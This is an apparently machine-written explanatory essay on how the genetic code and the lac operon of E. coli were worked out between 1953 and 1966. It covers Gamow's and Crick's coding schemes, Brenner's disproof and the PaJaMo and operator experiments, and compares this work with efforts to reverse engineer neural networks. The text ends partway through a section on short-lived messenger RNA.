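# How the genetic code and the lac operon were worked out so quickly, and whether neural networks can be read the same way

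## The two problems, and what was known in 1953

The genetic code is the correspondence between the chemical letters of a gene and the amino acids of a protein. The lac operon is a group of neighbouring genes that the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* uses to digest lactose, the sugar in milk. The bacterium keeps these genes switched off until lactose is present. In 1953 nobody could explain either the code or the operon. By 1961 Jacques Monod, François Jacob and their colleagues at the Pasteur Institute in Paris had an account of how the bacterium switches the lactose genes on and off. By 1966 biologists had a table that gave the meaning of nearly all sixty-four words of the code. Some researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language models, hope to explain those networks in a comparable way. Whether they can expect to progress as fast depends on what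 the biologists had to work with and what made their problems solvable.

### Genes, proteins and the organisms

A protein consists of one or more long chains of amino acids, small molecules that link head to tail. Amino acids come in twenty common kinds, and a typical chain contains several hundred of them. Their order determines how the chain folds and so what the protein can do. Enzymes are proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions. Beta-galactosidase, the enzyme central to the lactose work, splits lactose into two simpler sugars.

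DNA is also a long chain, but a more monotonous one. Its backbone alternates sugar and phosphate, and each sugar carries one of four bases: adenine, guanine, cytosine or thymine (A, G, C and T). *Molecular Structure of Nucleic Acids* (Watson and Crick, April 1953) proposed that two such chains coil round each other with the bases on the inside, A always opposite T and G opposite C, so that the sequence of one chain fixes the sequence of the other. RNA is chemically similar to DNA, but has a slightly different sugar, is usually a single chain, and has uracil (U) in place of thymine.

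A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually specifies one protein. George Beadle and Edward Tatum arrived at a version of this rule, "one gene, one enzyme", in 1941 from work on a mould, before anyone knew for certain what genes are made of. A mutation is a heritable change in a gene. For example, one base may replace another, or the gene may gain or lose a base. An organism that carries a mutation is a mutant.

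*E. coli* grows quickly in a simple solution with a single sugar as its food, so it is easy to see how a given sugar affects it. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria and multiply rapidly inside them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology*, Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology, chose to study phages because he believed even the fruit fly was too complex for the question he cared about.

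### Four bases, twenty amino acids

For a long time most biologists supposed that genes were proteins. Proteins have twenty building blocks and DNA has only four, so DNA seemed too simple to store genetic information. Many biologists therefore doubted the result when Oswald Avery and his colleagues showed in 1944 that DNA can produce heritable changes in bacteria. Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase added evidence for DNA's role in 1952 by tracking the chemical components of phages as they entered bacteria.

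The double helix then removed much of the difficulty. Its backbone is regular, but the base pairs can follow one another in any order, so a long molecule can carry an enormous number of different messages. Five weeks after their first paper, Watson and Crick (1953) concluded in *Genetical Implications of the Structure of Deoxyribonucleic Acid* that the base sequence was probably "the code which carries the genetical information". They cautioned that the structure still needed a more extensive comparison with the X-ray data, and they called their scheme for how DNA copies itself speculative.

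If the sequence of bases is a code, it presumably specifies the sequence of amino acids. *On the Genetic Code* (Crick, 1962) sets out the arithmetic. One base cannot stand for one amino acid, since there are four bases and twenty amino acids. Pairs of bases give 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, which is too few. Triplets give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which is enough but leaves an awkward surplus. The number twenty itself took work to establish, because the biochemical literature was scattered and confused. Watson and Crick drew up the now standard list of amino acids only in the summer of 1953, in response to a letter from the physicist George Gamow.

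The counting leaves most of the problem open. A codon, as biologists now use the word, is three successive bases of RNA that specify one amino acid or the end of a protein. Divided into threes from the left, the sequence UUUCAUAAA gives UUU, CAU and AAA, which are now known to stand for phenylalanine, histidine and lysine. Starting one base later gives UUC and AUA, which stand for phenylalanine and isoleucine. Each such grouping is a reading frame, and nothing in the regular backbone marks the right one. Nobody in 1953 knew whether neighbouring codons shared bases, whether several codons could stand for one amino acid, whether some stood for none, or whether a bacterium and a rabbit used the same code.

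The obvious way to work out the code would have been to compare the order of bases in a long stretch of a gene with the order of amino acids in the protein it specifies. In the early 1950s Frederick Sanger was working out the order of the amino acids in insulin, but there was no practical method for finding the order of the bases. In a lecture in May 1966, published as *The genetic code*, Crick (1967) still gave this as the reason biologists had to work indirectly.

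Scientists understood the machinery of protein synthesis no better than the code. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957*, two theories competed in the early 1950s. In one, enzymes joined the amino acids step by step. In the other, each protein formed on its own template, which was a gene. The double helix strengthened the template theory, at least for the scientists who were paying attention to it (many were not), but it did not show how a template could work.

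By 1966 Crick could describe the process in outline. An enzyme copies one strand of a gene into short-lived messenger RNA. A ribosome, a particle of RNA and protein, moves along the messenger and builds the protein by adding one amino acid for each codon. Each amino acid arrives attached to a transfer RNA, a small RNA that recognises the codon by pairing bases with it. In 1953 nobody had identified messenger RNA or transfer RNA.

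### An enzyme that appears when there is work for it

The second problem was half a century old by then. A bacterium contains some enzymes whatever it lives on, but others appear in quantity only when the medium contains their substrate, the substance they act on. Monod (1965), in *From enzymatic adaptation to allosteric transitions*, credited Émile Duclaux with discovering this "enzymatic adaptation" at the end of the nineteenth century. Monod had never heard of it when he encountered it in 1940.

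He was measuring how fast bacteria grow on different sugars, and he tried giving them two at once. With some pairs the culture grew normally, but with others it grew, stopped completely, and then grew again. *Diauxic Inhibition* (Blaiseau and Holmes, 2021) describes how he explained the two phases. The amount of growth in the first phase varied with the quantity of one sugar, and the amount in the second with the quantity of the other, so the bacteria were using up the first sugar before they started on the second. In mixtures with glucose, they used the glucose first. The sugars used second seemed to be those that require an adaptive enzyme.

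That curve raises two questions: why does a sugar like lactose cause cells to make the enzyme that breaks it down, and why does glucose prevent this? Blaiseau and Holmes argue that the second question occupied Monod all his life and that historians have neglected it. The work that led to the operon addressed the first question.

The sugar might have caused the cell to build the enzyme from scratch, or it might have converted a precursor already in the cell into working enzyme. For some years Monod took the second possibility as his working hypothesis. An early wartime experiment suggested the first, because chemicals that cut off the cell's energy supply also blocked adaptation to lactose, as one would expect if the cell had to synthesise something. Monod and his colleagues later measured the enzyme against the growth of total bacterial protein and found a pattern that strongly suggested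 assembly from amino acids. Experiments with isotopic tracers, which he did with David Hogness and Melvin Cohn, confirmed that the enzyme was new protein. It was also stable once made, so a rise in enzyme activity was a reliable measure of how much enzyme the cell was making.

The group also compared many chemical relatives of lactose. To their surprise, certain sulphur-containing ones, the thiogalactosides, made the bacteria produce large amounts of the enzyme even though it could not split them, while phenylgalactoside, which the enzyme split readily, had no such effect. An inducer, then, is a small molecule whose presence switches a gene on, whether or not the enzyme can digest it. Monod inferred that it must act on some still unidentified constituent of the cell other than the enzyme. With thiogalactosides, experimenters could also now switch on production of the enzyme without feeding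 the bacteria.

Two further findings from these years suggested that the control of enzyme production was a process in its own right. The group isolated constitutive mutants, which make the enzyme with or without an inducer. Monod and Germaine Cohen-Bazire also tried to prove that induction was universal. That theory turned out to be wrong, but in testing it they found that the amino acid tryptophan stops bacteria from making an enzyme that produces it, the first known case of this kind.

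The coding problem was new and precisely stated, but there was almost no way to study it experimentally. Researchers working on lactose had a fast-growing organism, an enzyme that was easy to measure, and a choice of inducers, but no theory of how a small molecule could control a gene.

### The dates

The American Chemical Society's *Deciphering the Genetic Code* and Tamura (2016), in *The Genetic Code*, give the main dates for the code. The review *The Operon as a Conundrum of Gene Dynamics and Biochemical Constraints* gives the start and end dates of the lactose work proper, though one could date its start as early as 1940. In the right-hand column, a repressor is a protein that binds to DNA and keeps nearby genes switched off, and an operon is a group of neighbouring genes that the cell switches on and off together.

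| Year | Genetic code | Lactose genes |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Watson and Crick: double helix | |
| 1954 | Gamow: DNA as a direct template for protein | |
| 1955 | Crick: prediction of transfer RNA | |
| 1957 | Crick: lecture on protein synthesis | Jacob and Monod: joint work begins |
| 1958 | Hoagland, Zamecnik and colleagues: transfer RNA | |
| 1959 | | Pardee, Jacob and Monod: repressor |
| 1960 | | Jacob, Perrin, Sánchez and Monod: operon |
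| 1961 | Nirenberg and Matthaei: first codon; Crick, Barnett, Brenner and Watts-Tobin: triplets | Jacob and Monod: full operon model |
| 1964 | Nirenberg and Leder: order of bases within codons | |
| 1966 | Nirenberg, Khorana and others: codon table | |

One codon, UGA, remained unassigned a little longer, until Brenner, Barnett, Katz and Crick showed in 1967 that it marks the end of a protein.

### What it means to reverse engineer something

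Someone has reverse engineered a system if they can explain what its parts do and predict from that explanation what will happen when a part changes. The comparison between cells and networks needs this stricter definition because people use "reverse engineering" for anything from a list of a machine's parts to a full set of blueprints.

The codon table meets this standard. UUU stands for phenylalanine and UAU for tyrosine, so a mutation that changes the middle U to A should replace phenylalanine with tyrosine. Replacing phenylalanine with lysine requires changing all three bases, so a single-base mutation should never do it.

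The operon model also meets this test, in a different way. In *L'opéron* (1960), Jacob, Perrin and colleagues proposed that the repressor acts through a particular site beside the lactose genes, which they called the operator. They predicted that if damage stopped the operator from responding to the repressor, the genes beside it would stay on permanently, even in a cell with a working repressor. The damage would affect only genes on the same piece of DNA. If a mutation instead knocked out the gene for the repressor, a second, intact copy of that gene elsewhere in the cell would restore control. Jacob and colleagues made these predictions without knowing whether the repressor acts on the DNA itself or on some copy of it, so an account can pass the test with much of the chemistry missing.

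A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the beginning of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a very long series of simple calculations. The calculations are arranged in layers, each working on the results of the one before. At each step, the network multiplies the incoming values by numbers called weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. The intermediate results, called activations, differ with every input. In transformers, the design behind most language models, components called attention heads carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. In training, an automatic procedure runs through an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The trained network works although nobody designed it part by part, and mechanistic interpretability is the research that tries to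 explain its behaviour by its internal computations. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to Chris Olah in 2020 and finds that definitions of it often mention reverse engineering, by analogy with a programmer who recovers readable source code from a compiled program. It also finds that some people use a narrow technical definition, which requires the research to show which internal steps cause the output, while others use a broader one that includes any study of a model's internals. The two cases from biology appeal to people in this field because the biologists also had a working system without a designer or a manual, and they learned much by altering a part and watching the result. Network researchers can do the same, which Saphra and Wiegreffe consider an advantage over studying the human brain.

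## Theory alone: the coding schemes of 1953 to 1961

In the 1950s nobody could read the bases of a gene. Physicists and a handful of biologists spent eight years trying to deduce the code with little more to go on than the structure of DNA, a few protein sequences, and the fact that four bases had to specify twenty amino acids. The particular codes they proposed were wrong, but some of their more general ideas about how a cell might use a code were right.

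### Gamow's diamonds

George Gamow, a cosmologist with no experience in biology, wrote to Watson and Crick in July 1953. According to *The Roots of Bioinformatics* (Searls, 2010), the letter treated the DNA of each chromosome as one long number written in base four, which turned the coding problem into a purely formal one.

His first answer was also a physical model. He supposed that amino acids fit directly into diamond-shaped cavities along the double helix, each kind into a cavity of its own shape, and then link into a chain. Four bases sit at the corners of each cavity. Two of them form a base pair, so one determines the other and only three corners vary freely, which gives 64 triplets. But Gamow treated mirror-image cavities as equivalent. The top and bottom bases can then form only ten combinations (four with the same base twice, six with two different bases). The pair across the middle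 is either A with T or G with C, so there are 10 × 2 = 20 kinds of cavity.

In this scheme neighbouring triplets overlap. GACT, for example, contains the triplets GAC and ACT, each of which specifies an amino acid. A protein of 100 amino acids would need only 102 bases, where a code without overlap needs 300. There would also be no reading frame to find, because every triplet would be read. The geometry gave the number of amino acids, twenty, which otherwise had no explanation.

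Crick was not persuaded, and in early 1955 he circulated his objections, which Fry (2022) lists in *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA*. Gamow's cavities had no direction, so the same DNA would produce a chain and its reverse equally often. More seriously, Crick could see nothing in DNA or RNA that would attract one amino acid and not another: "Where are the knobby hydrophobic surfaces to distinguish valine from leucine and isoleucine?" The oily side chains of these three amino acids differ only slightly, and a nucleic acid mostly offers places for hydrogen bonds, the weak bonds that hold base pairs together.

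Gamow had founded the RNA Tie Club, whose twenty members, one for each amino acid, exchanged informal notes on the code. He kept working on the problem with the biologist Martynas Ycas, using hundreds of hours of computing time on MANIAC, a machine built for weapons research. They first tried to rescue overlapping codes, then tested codes without overlap. By 1955 they had arrived at a code in which the order of the bases within a triplet makes no difference. This also gives twenty combinations: four with one base three times, twelve with one base twice, and four with three different bases.

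### Brenner's disproof

The diamond code itself failed early, because Crick showed that it could not produce known amino acid sequences. But its supporters could keep the overlap and assign the triplets to amino acids differently, and there were far too many possible assignments to check. In a 1994 interview, Web of Stories' *Overlapping triplet code*, Sydney Brenner recalled a computer specialist's calculation that a computer a million times more powerful than the one available would have had to start work in the last days of Rome to eliminate them all.

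Brenner got round this by looking at neighbouring amino acids. In an overlapping code, four bases in a row, such as GACU, determine two neighbouring amino acids, one through GAC and one through ACU. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 runs of four bases, but 20 × 20 = 400 possible pairs of amino acids. At least 144 pairs could therefore not occur in any protein, whichever amino acid each triplet stood for. Finding more than 256 different pairs would refute every code of this kind.

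In 1954 they did not have enough sequences for that. Brenner treated the known ones as a random sample and calculated that such a severe restriction was unlikely, which fell short of a proof. *On the Impossibility of All Overlapping Triplet Codes in Information Transfer* (Brenner, 1957) gave the proof, using a count that needs fewer sequences. In an overlapping code, only four triplets can follow GAC (ACA, ACC, ACG and ACU), and only four can precede it. An amino acid with a single triplet can therefore have at most four different neighbours on each side. If thirteen different amino acids follow a given amino acid in the known proteins, that amino acid needs at least four triplets. Brenner added up these minimums for all the amino acids, and the total exceeded 64, the number of possible triplets.

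He had to pool sequences from different species, so his argument assumes that they all use the same code. It also leaves open codes in which neighbouring triplets share only one base. Two such triplets span five bases, and the 1,024 possible runs of five bases are more than enough for the 400 possible pairs of amino acids. Around 1960, Wittmann, and separately Tsugita and Fraenkel-Conrat, treated the RNA of tobacco mosaic virus with nitrous acid, which alters individual bases. In a fully overlapping code each base belongs to three triplets, so one altered base should generally change three amino acids in a row. Usually only one changed, and where two did, they were not neighbours.

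### A code without commas

Without overlap, the problem of the reading frame returns. In *Comma-less Codes*, another note for the Tie Club, Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) considered two solutions. The cell might fill the template strictly from one end, or only some triplets might stand for amino acids, chosen so that triplets read in the wrong frame never do. They had no evidence for or against the first idea, so they worked out the second.

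How many amino acids could such a code specify? Suppose AAA stood for one. Two of that amino acid in a row would be AAAAAA, and a reader who started one base late would find AAA again. So AAA must be nonsense, and so must CCC, GGG and UUU, which leaves 60 triplets. These fall into twenty sets of three rotations, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. If ACG has a meaning, the sequence ACGACG must be possible, and it contains both CGA and GAC out of frame. Both must therefore be nonsense. At most one triplet from each set can have a meaning:

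(64 − 4) / 3 = 20

This is only an upper limit. The same reasoning allows six words of two bases, but Crick and colleagues noted that only five are possible. For triplets, they found a set that reaches the limit. With the bases in any fixed order, say A, C, G, U, a triplet is in the set if its middle base comes after its first and not before its third. The rule accepts two triplets with C in the middle, six with G and twelve with U, which makes twenty.

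The set works because, when any two accepted triplets are side by side, the rule rejects both triplets that straddle the boundary. Starting one base late gives a triplet that begins with the middle and last bases of the first accepted triplet. That last base never comes later in the order than the middle one, so the rule rejects the new triplet. Starting two bases late gives a triplet that ends with the first and middle bases of the second accepted triplet. That middle base always comes later in the order than the first, so the rule rejects this triplet too.

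The result was beautiful, but the note described it cautiously, as something that might conceivably have some biological importance, "but in any case it makes a nice problem". *Codes Without Commas* (1957) presented the argument in print the following year.

Then in 1961 Nirenberg and Matthaei found that RNA containing only U makes a cell-free system produce chains of phenylalanine. This refuted the hypothesis that the code is comma-free, because UUU can have no meaning in such a code (Fimmel, Saleh and Strüngmann, 2024, *Forbidden codon combinations in error-detecting circular codes*). Under the actual codon table, none of the 408 comma-free sets of twenty triplets covers more than thirteen of the twenty amino acids (Fayazi, Fimmel and Strüngmann, 2021, *Equivalence classes of circular codes induced by permutation groups*). The cell starts at a fixed point and reads three bases at a time,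 which is closer to the solution that Crick and colleagues had set aside.

The diamond code, the code that ignored order and the comma-free code all gave exactly twenty, the number of amino acids, but for unrelated reasons. Evidently it is not very hard to get twenty from four bases and three positions, so the match that made each scheme so attractive was weak evidence for it.

### What the theorists got right

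In a lecture in London in September 1957, Crick set out what he called the sequence hypothesis, which holds that the order of bases in a piece of nucleic acid, and nothing else about it, encodes the order of amino acids in a protein. He also supposed that a protein folds by itself once the chain is complete. If so, a cell needs no separate instructions for the protein's three-dimensional shape, and the remaining problem is how one sequence determines the other. Crick had little direct evidence for this, but it was essentially right, and all the later work on the code relied on it.

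Crick's other successful idea grew out of his objection to Gamow: if amino acids cannot recognise bases, something else has to match the two. In *On Degenerate Templates and the Adaptor Hypothesis*, the note in which he had criticised the diamond code, he proposed that a special enzyme joins each amino acid to a small adaptor molecule. The adaptor then attaches to the template by hydrogen bonds, much as one strand of DNA attaches to the other. In the simplest version there would be twenty adaptors and twenty enzymes. The note also introduced the idea of a degenerate code, in which several combinations of bases can stand for the same amino acid.

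Hardly anyone took up Crick's adaptor hypothesis. Watson wrote back that he disliked it. Brenner recalled decades later that when Crick presented it to biochemists in London in 1956, some of them answered that if the twenty enzymes it required existed, they would already have discovered them.

At that time, Mahlon Hoagland and Paul Zamecnik in Boston were discovering them, without having heard of Crick's hypothesis. Fry describes how they did it. Zamecnik's laboratory had developed a cell-free system, an extract of broken rat liver cells that could still make protein in a test tube. The researchers added radioactive amino acids and measured how much of the radioactivity ended up in protein. Philip Siekevitz separated the extract into fractions with a centrifuge. Neither the fraction containing the ribosomes nor the remaining liquid could make protein alone, but together they worked as well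 as the whole extract. The liquid therefore had to contain something essential.

Part of it was a group of enzymes that activate amino acids, which Hoagland reported in 1955. The rest was a small kind of RNA. When the group added radioactive leucine and a source of energy to the liquid, the leucine became firmly attached to this RNA. Hoagland then isolated the loaded RNA, removed the free amino acids and added it to the ribosome fraction. Most of the radioactivity quickly moved from the RNA into protein, even when a large excess of non-radioactive leucine was present. If the radioactive leucine had first come loose and mixed with the rest, very little of it would have reached the protein, so the RNA was a true intermediate. The group announced the finding in 1957, and biochemists later named the molecule transfer RNA.

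Hoagland learned of the adaptor hypothesis from Watson at the end of 1956 and saw at once that it explained his results. Crick had proposed the hypothesis but was slower to see the connection. He had imagined an adaptor of three bases or a few more, whereas Zamecnik's measurements gave about sixty, and he doubted that anything so large could get into the site of protein synthesis. He suggested that enzymes cut the RNA into pieces three bases long, each carrying an amino acid. Hoagland looked for such pieces for some years, and in late 1960 he and Lucy Comly reported that they could find none.

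Fry concludes that the hypothesis was brilliant but had little effect on working scientists, and he found no record of anyone setting out to test it before experiments revealed the molecules it predicted. It probably did not speed up their discovery, and Crick's wrong guess about their size delayed the Boston group somewhat. Still, Crick had correctly described an unknown class of molecules and what they do. He reasoned from what nucleic acids can and cannot bind, which was a much better guide than the number of amino acids, twenty.

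### How large the search was

Adaptors made the code harder to deduce. If amino acids fitted directly onto bases, theorists could hope to work out the coding table from the shapes of the molecules. With adaptors, a codon's meaning depends on which amino acid an enzyme attaches to which adaptor, and the chemistry of base pairing allows any assignment.

The number of conceivable tables is enormous. By the author's own calculation, if each of the 64 codons can stand for any of the twenty amino acids or for the end of the chain, it has 21 possible meanings, and the number of tables is

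21⁶⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁴

Yet picking one meaning out of 21 takes only about 4.4 bits (log₂ 21 ≈ 4.39), so the whole table of 64 codons holds 64 × 4.39 ≈ 281 bits, about as much as sixty letters typed at random.

Which figure matters depends on the kind of test available. Gamow and Ycas could only propose a complete scheme and compare its consequences with known proteins, so they faced something like the first figure. An experimenter who can determine the meaning of one codon without knowing the others faces 64 separate questions. Even trying every codon with every amino acid takes only 64 × 20 = 1,280 trials. This shortcut works only if a codon keeps the same meaning whatever stands next to it, which is very nearly true, although nobody could have been sure of it in 1953. It also requires a way to test a single codon, and none existed until 1961.

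## Bacterial matings and mutants: the lac operon, 1957 to 1961

By 1957 François Jacob and Jacques Monod, in Paris, could choose which lactose genes a bacterium contained, and even the minute those genes arrived, and then measure how much enzyme it made. This let them test one gene at a time, while the coding theorists had no way to test individual codons. They relied almost entirely on experiments with living bacteria to work out how the cell controls these genes, before anyone had isolated the molecules responsible.

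### Growth in two phases

Monod first saw growth in two phases in 1940, in bacteria feeding on a mixture of sucrose and dextrin. Blaiseau and Holmes recount that he then tested many other mixtures on three species. He called a sugar "A" if bacteria grew without a pause when it was mixed with glucose, and "B" if they paused.

Monod tested whether the pause was just the time that bacteria needed to adapt to the B sugar. He grew some on a B sugar beforehand, so that they had already adapted, and then gave them a mixture. They still paused, though less markedly. They also paused if he added an A sugar when they were already consuming the B sugar, and even a short time on an A sugar made them lose their adaptation. Monod concluded that A sugars suppress the enzymes that bacteria need for B sugars.

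So he had evidence of suppression from the start, but his early theory of how an inducer works included nothing like a repressor. He supposed that different sugars compete for a precursor already in the cell, and that each sugar shapes it into the matching enzyme. The tracer experiments of the 1950s forced him to give up this theory.

Monod kept one part of the theory, the assumption that a cell makes beta-galactosidase only when an inducer is present. Constitutive mutants make the enzyme with no inducer in the medium, so he supposed that they produce their own. This was a reasonable guess at the time. *Induced enzyme synthesis*, a 1959 review, still described the data as insufficient to single out one explanation of why some systems need an inducer and others do not.

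### The tools

Monod had studied maltose as well as lactose. In a 2005 preface to the operon paper he wrote with colleagues, Jacob recalled that the lactose system was easier to handle and allowed more experiments.

One reason was the assay. Beta-galactosidase splits a synthetic compound called ONPG as well as lactose. One of the products of ONPG is yellow, so the depth of the colour shows how much enzyme a sample contains. According to *Mechanistic aspects of IPTG (isopropylthio-β-galactoside) transport across the cytoplasmic membrane* (Simas, Pessoa Junior and Long, 2023), the method was simple and cheap, and biologists identified the main components of the lac operon less than ten years after ONPG was invented. The group could use thiogalactosides such as TMG and IPTG as inducers. The enzyme does not break these down, so an experimenter can add a dose at a chosen minute and rely on it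 to remain.

The group also had mutants in three genes, z, y and i. A plus sign marks the normal version of a gene and a minus sign a defective one. The z gene specifies beta-galactosidase, and z⁻ bacteria cannot make the working enzyme under any conditions. The y gene specifies a permease, a protein that lets lactose into the cell. *Beyond Reductionism and Emergence* (Racine, 2016) describes how Monod and Georges Cohen inferred that the permease exists from puzzling mutants that could make beta-galactosidase but could not use lactose. The i gene determines whether the cell needs an inducer to make beta-galactosidase. Normal bacteria (i⁺) need one, but constitutive mutants (i⁻) make the enzyme all the time. These mutants turned out to make permease all the time as well, which suggested to Monod that one genetic factor controls both.

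Monod needed a way to put two versions of these genes into the same cell. An ordinary *E. coli* cell has only one copy of each gene, so it doesn't show which of two versions is dominant. Bacterial mating, which Jacob and Élie Wollman had been studying at the other end of the corridor, provided a way. A donor cell, or "male", attaches to a recipient and passes it a copy of its chromosome. Jacob and Wollman interrupted mating at different times by putting the bacteria in a blender, which separated the pairs and broke the chromosome. They found that the chromosome always enters from one end and at a nearly constant speed, so they could map genes by the minute each one arrived.

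A bacterium that has received lactose genes through mating is a partial diploid, with a second copy of some of its genes. In *The PA JA MO-PA JA MA experiment*, an interview recorded in 2004, Jacob said that mating became an exceptional system for analysing how cells work once he and Wollman understood it this well. Experimenters could introduce a gene into a cell that had never contained it and watch what happened from the first minute.

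### The experiment of Pardee, Jacob and Monod

Arthur Pardee came to Monod's laboratory on sabbatical from Berkeley in 1957. Biologists now call the experiment he did there with Jacob and Monod "PaJaMo", from the first letters of their names. The three wanted to know, among other things, whether z and i were two genes or one. Mutations in z and i lay extremely close together on the chromosome, so the two could well have been parts of a single gene.

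They mated z⁺i⁺ donors with z⁻i⁻ recipients without inducer. The donors had a working z gene but needed an inducer, and the recipients needed no inducer but had a broken z gene, so neither strain could make the enzyme by itself. Any enzyme had to come from a recipient that had received the z⁺ gene. To make sure of this, they used donors sensitive to streptomycin and the phage T6, and recipients resistant to both. As Memorial University's *PAJAMO Experiment* notes, they could then measure synthesis in the recipients alone.

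If z and i were parts of one gene, i could affect only the z on the same piece of DNA. The z⁺ gene entered together with i⁺, so the recipients should have made no enzyme at any time without an inducer. Under Monod's internal-inducer hypothesis, the i⁻ recipients should already have been full of inducer and kept producing it, so they should have started making the enzyme as soon as z⁺ arrived and never stopped.

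The recipients began to make the enzyme three or four minutes after the gene entered and stopped about two hours later. When the experimenters then added an inducer, production restarted at once. They concluded in 1959 that the active i gene controls a product which, when present in the cytoplasm (the contents of the cell around the DNA), prevents the synthesis of the enzyme (quoted in Qiao, 2025, *PaJoMo ZI Mutation Graph*).

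Each part of the curve fits this explanation. An i⁻ recipient contains no repressor, so nothing represses the z⁺ gene when it arrives. But i⁺ arrives with it and begins to make repressor, which accumulates until it shuts z⁺ off. The inducer then restarts production by counteracting the repressor. The restart also shows that the z⁺ gene and the protein-making machinery still worked.

The group also did the reverse cross, sending z⁻i⁻ genes into z⁺i⁺ recipients, and without an inducer these cells made no enzyme. The recipients in both crosses ended up with the same genes, but they behaved differently because the i⁺ cells already contained repressor. On Monod's theory, the incoming i⁻ gene should have produced its inducer and started enzyme synthesis.

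An internal inducer could still explain the results if every cell made one and the i⁺ gene produced an enzyme that destroyed it. The recipients in the first cross would then contain the inducer at the start and lose it as i⁺ took effect, which would give the same curve. The experiment proved that i⁺ makes something that travels through the cell and stops the synthesis of β-galactosidase, but it did not show whether that substance acts on the genes directly.

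The phage work made a direct repressor more plausible. Some bacteria harmlessly carry the DNA of a phage called lambda in their own chromosome. When Jacob and Wollman mated such donors with recipients that had no lambda, the dormant phage became active in the recipients and destroyed them. This looks like the lac experiment with different genes. The donor contains something that keeps the phage genes off, and the genes escape this control when they enter a recipient that lacks it. Pardee, Jacob and Monod proposed that a repressor works in both cases. They left open what the repressor is made of and whether it acts on the gene itself or on a product of the gene in the cytoplasm.

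### A product or a site?

If the repressor controls both beta-galactosidase and permease, it must act on something shared by their genes, z and y. Jacob, Monod, David Perrin and Carmen Sánchez proposed in 1960 that this is the operator, a site beside the two genes. They had predicted that damage to the operator would affect only the genes next to it. To test this, they needed cells that would keep two sets of lactose genes, which the earlier matings did not produce. They used F-Lac, a small separate piece of DNA that carries a second set of lactose genes and moves easily from one bacterium to another.

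Jacob and colleagues looked for operator mutants in cells that had two working copies of i. This excluded ordinary i⁻ mutants, because a cell that loses one copy still has the other, and two rare mutations in the same cell are very unlikely. A cell that still made the enzyme all the time therefore probably had a different kind of mutation. They called the mutants they found this way oᶜ, for constitutive operator.

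They could also distinguish the activity of the two sets of genes, because some z⁻ mutants still make a protein that antibodies recognise but that does not work as an enzyme. In a cell with one z⁺ gene and one z⁻ gene of this type, the amount of working enzyme shows how active the z⁺ gene is, and the amount of defective protein shows how active the z⁻ gene is.

The table shows only whether cells with the main combinations make working beta-galactosidase, and it includes the i mutations for comparison. A cell with an oᶜ operator makes less of the enzyme without an inducer than with one, so the table lists this as "some".

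| First set of genes | Second set | Without inducer | With inducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| i⁺ o⁺ z⁺ | none | no | yes |
| i⁻ o⁺ z⁺ | none | yes | yes |
| i⁻ o⁺ z⁺ | i⁺ o⁺ z⁻ | no | yes |
| i⁺ oᶜ z⁺ | none | some | yes |
| i⁺ oᶜ z⁺ | i⁺ o⁺ z⁻ | some | yes |
| i⁺ oᶜ z⁻ | i⁺ o⁺ z⁺ | no | yes |

In the third row, a normal copy of i on one piece of DNA restores control over a z gene on another. The i gene must therefore make a product that can move through the cell. An i⁻ mutation is recessive, meaning a normal second copy hides its effect.

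The last two rows are decisive because the two cells contain the same genes in different arrangements. Each has two copies of i⁺ and one each of oᶜ, o⁺, z⁺ and z⁻. When the damaged operator, oᶜ, is next to z⁺, the cell makes working enzyme without an inducer. When it is next to z⁻, the cell makes the defective protein without an inducer but needs one to make working enzyme. If the operator worked by releasing a substance into the cell, that substance would reach both sets of genes in either arrangement, and the two cells would behave alike. The operator must therefore be a site that affects only the genes attached to it.

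A broken z gene does not interfere with a working one, since a cell with one z⁺ and one z⁻ gene still makes the enzyme when the experimenter adds an inducer. Macmillan's *Discovery of the lac System*, a chapter of a genetics textbook, begins its account with this control.

Jacob and colleagues also had a second type of mutant, which had lost both beta-galactosidase and permease at once. Between one in ten million and one in a hundred million of these reverted to normal, which suggests a single small change in the DNA rather than the loss of a whole stretch. When the group added a second set of genes with a defect in only z or only y, the cell still lacked the protein that the defective gene would normally supply. They concluded that these mutants had operators so badly damaged that the genes they controlled could not work at all. These mutants were weaker evidence than the oᶜ mutants, because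 the experiments did not rule out other causes for the silencing of two neighbouring genes.

From these results the paper proposed a general unit between the single gene and the whole chromosome, the operon, which consists of an operator and the genes it controls. Such units would explain why bacteria so often have the genes for successive steps of a chemical pathway side by side. The proposal also implied that an experimenter could never induce one enzyme of an operon without the others.

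Jacob and Monod brought all of this together in a long 1961 review, *Genetic Regulatory Mechanisms in the Synthesis of Proteins*. As Racine points out, they still could not tell from the matings alone where the repressor acts. The review has one diagram in which the repressor attaches to the operator on the DNA, and another in which it attaches to a copy of the operator on the messenger. The results from the partial diploids fit both, because a messenger copied from a damaged operator would carry the damage, which would affect only the genes on that messenger. To choose between the diagrams, Jacob and Monod turned to how fast the cell starts and stops making the enzyme.

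### The short-lived messenger

Most biologists accepted that a gene does not make protein directly. In plant and animal cells, the genes are in the nucleus but proteins form on ribosomes outside it, so something has to carry the information out. A common view was that ribosomal RNA did this. Each gene would produce its own ribosomes, and each ribosome would make one kind of protein for as long as it lasted.

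This does not fit the mating experiment well. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a newly arrived gene makes k templates a minute and that templates break down at a rate d. After t minutes their number is

N(t) = (k/d)(1 − e^(−dt))

If templates are very stable, d is close to zero and N keeps growing roughly as kt, so the cell would make the enzyme slowly at first and then faster and faster. If templates last only a few minutes, N soon levels off at k/d, and the cell then makes the enzyme at a constant rate. In the mating experiment, the recipients were making the enzyme at nearly the full rate within minutes, and the rate then stayed constant.

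In a 1958 passage that Qiao reproduces, Pardee wrote that short-lived templates could explain the constant rate, but so could stable templates if they saturated the cell in a few minutes, so that extra ones made no difference. Monica Riley, working with Pardee and others, got better evidence by putting radioactive phosphorus into the donors' DNA. As the phosphorus decayed, it broke the introduced z⁺ gene, and the recipients lost the ability to make the enzyme. Stable templates would have outlasted the gene and kept production going.

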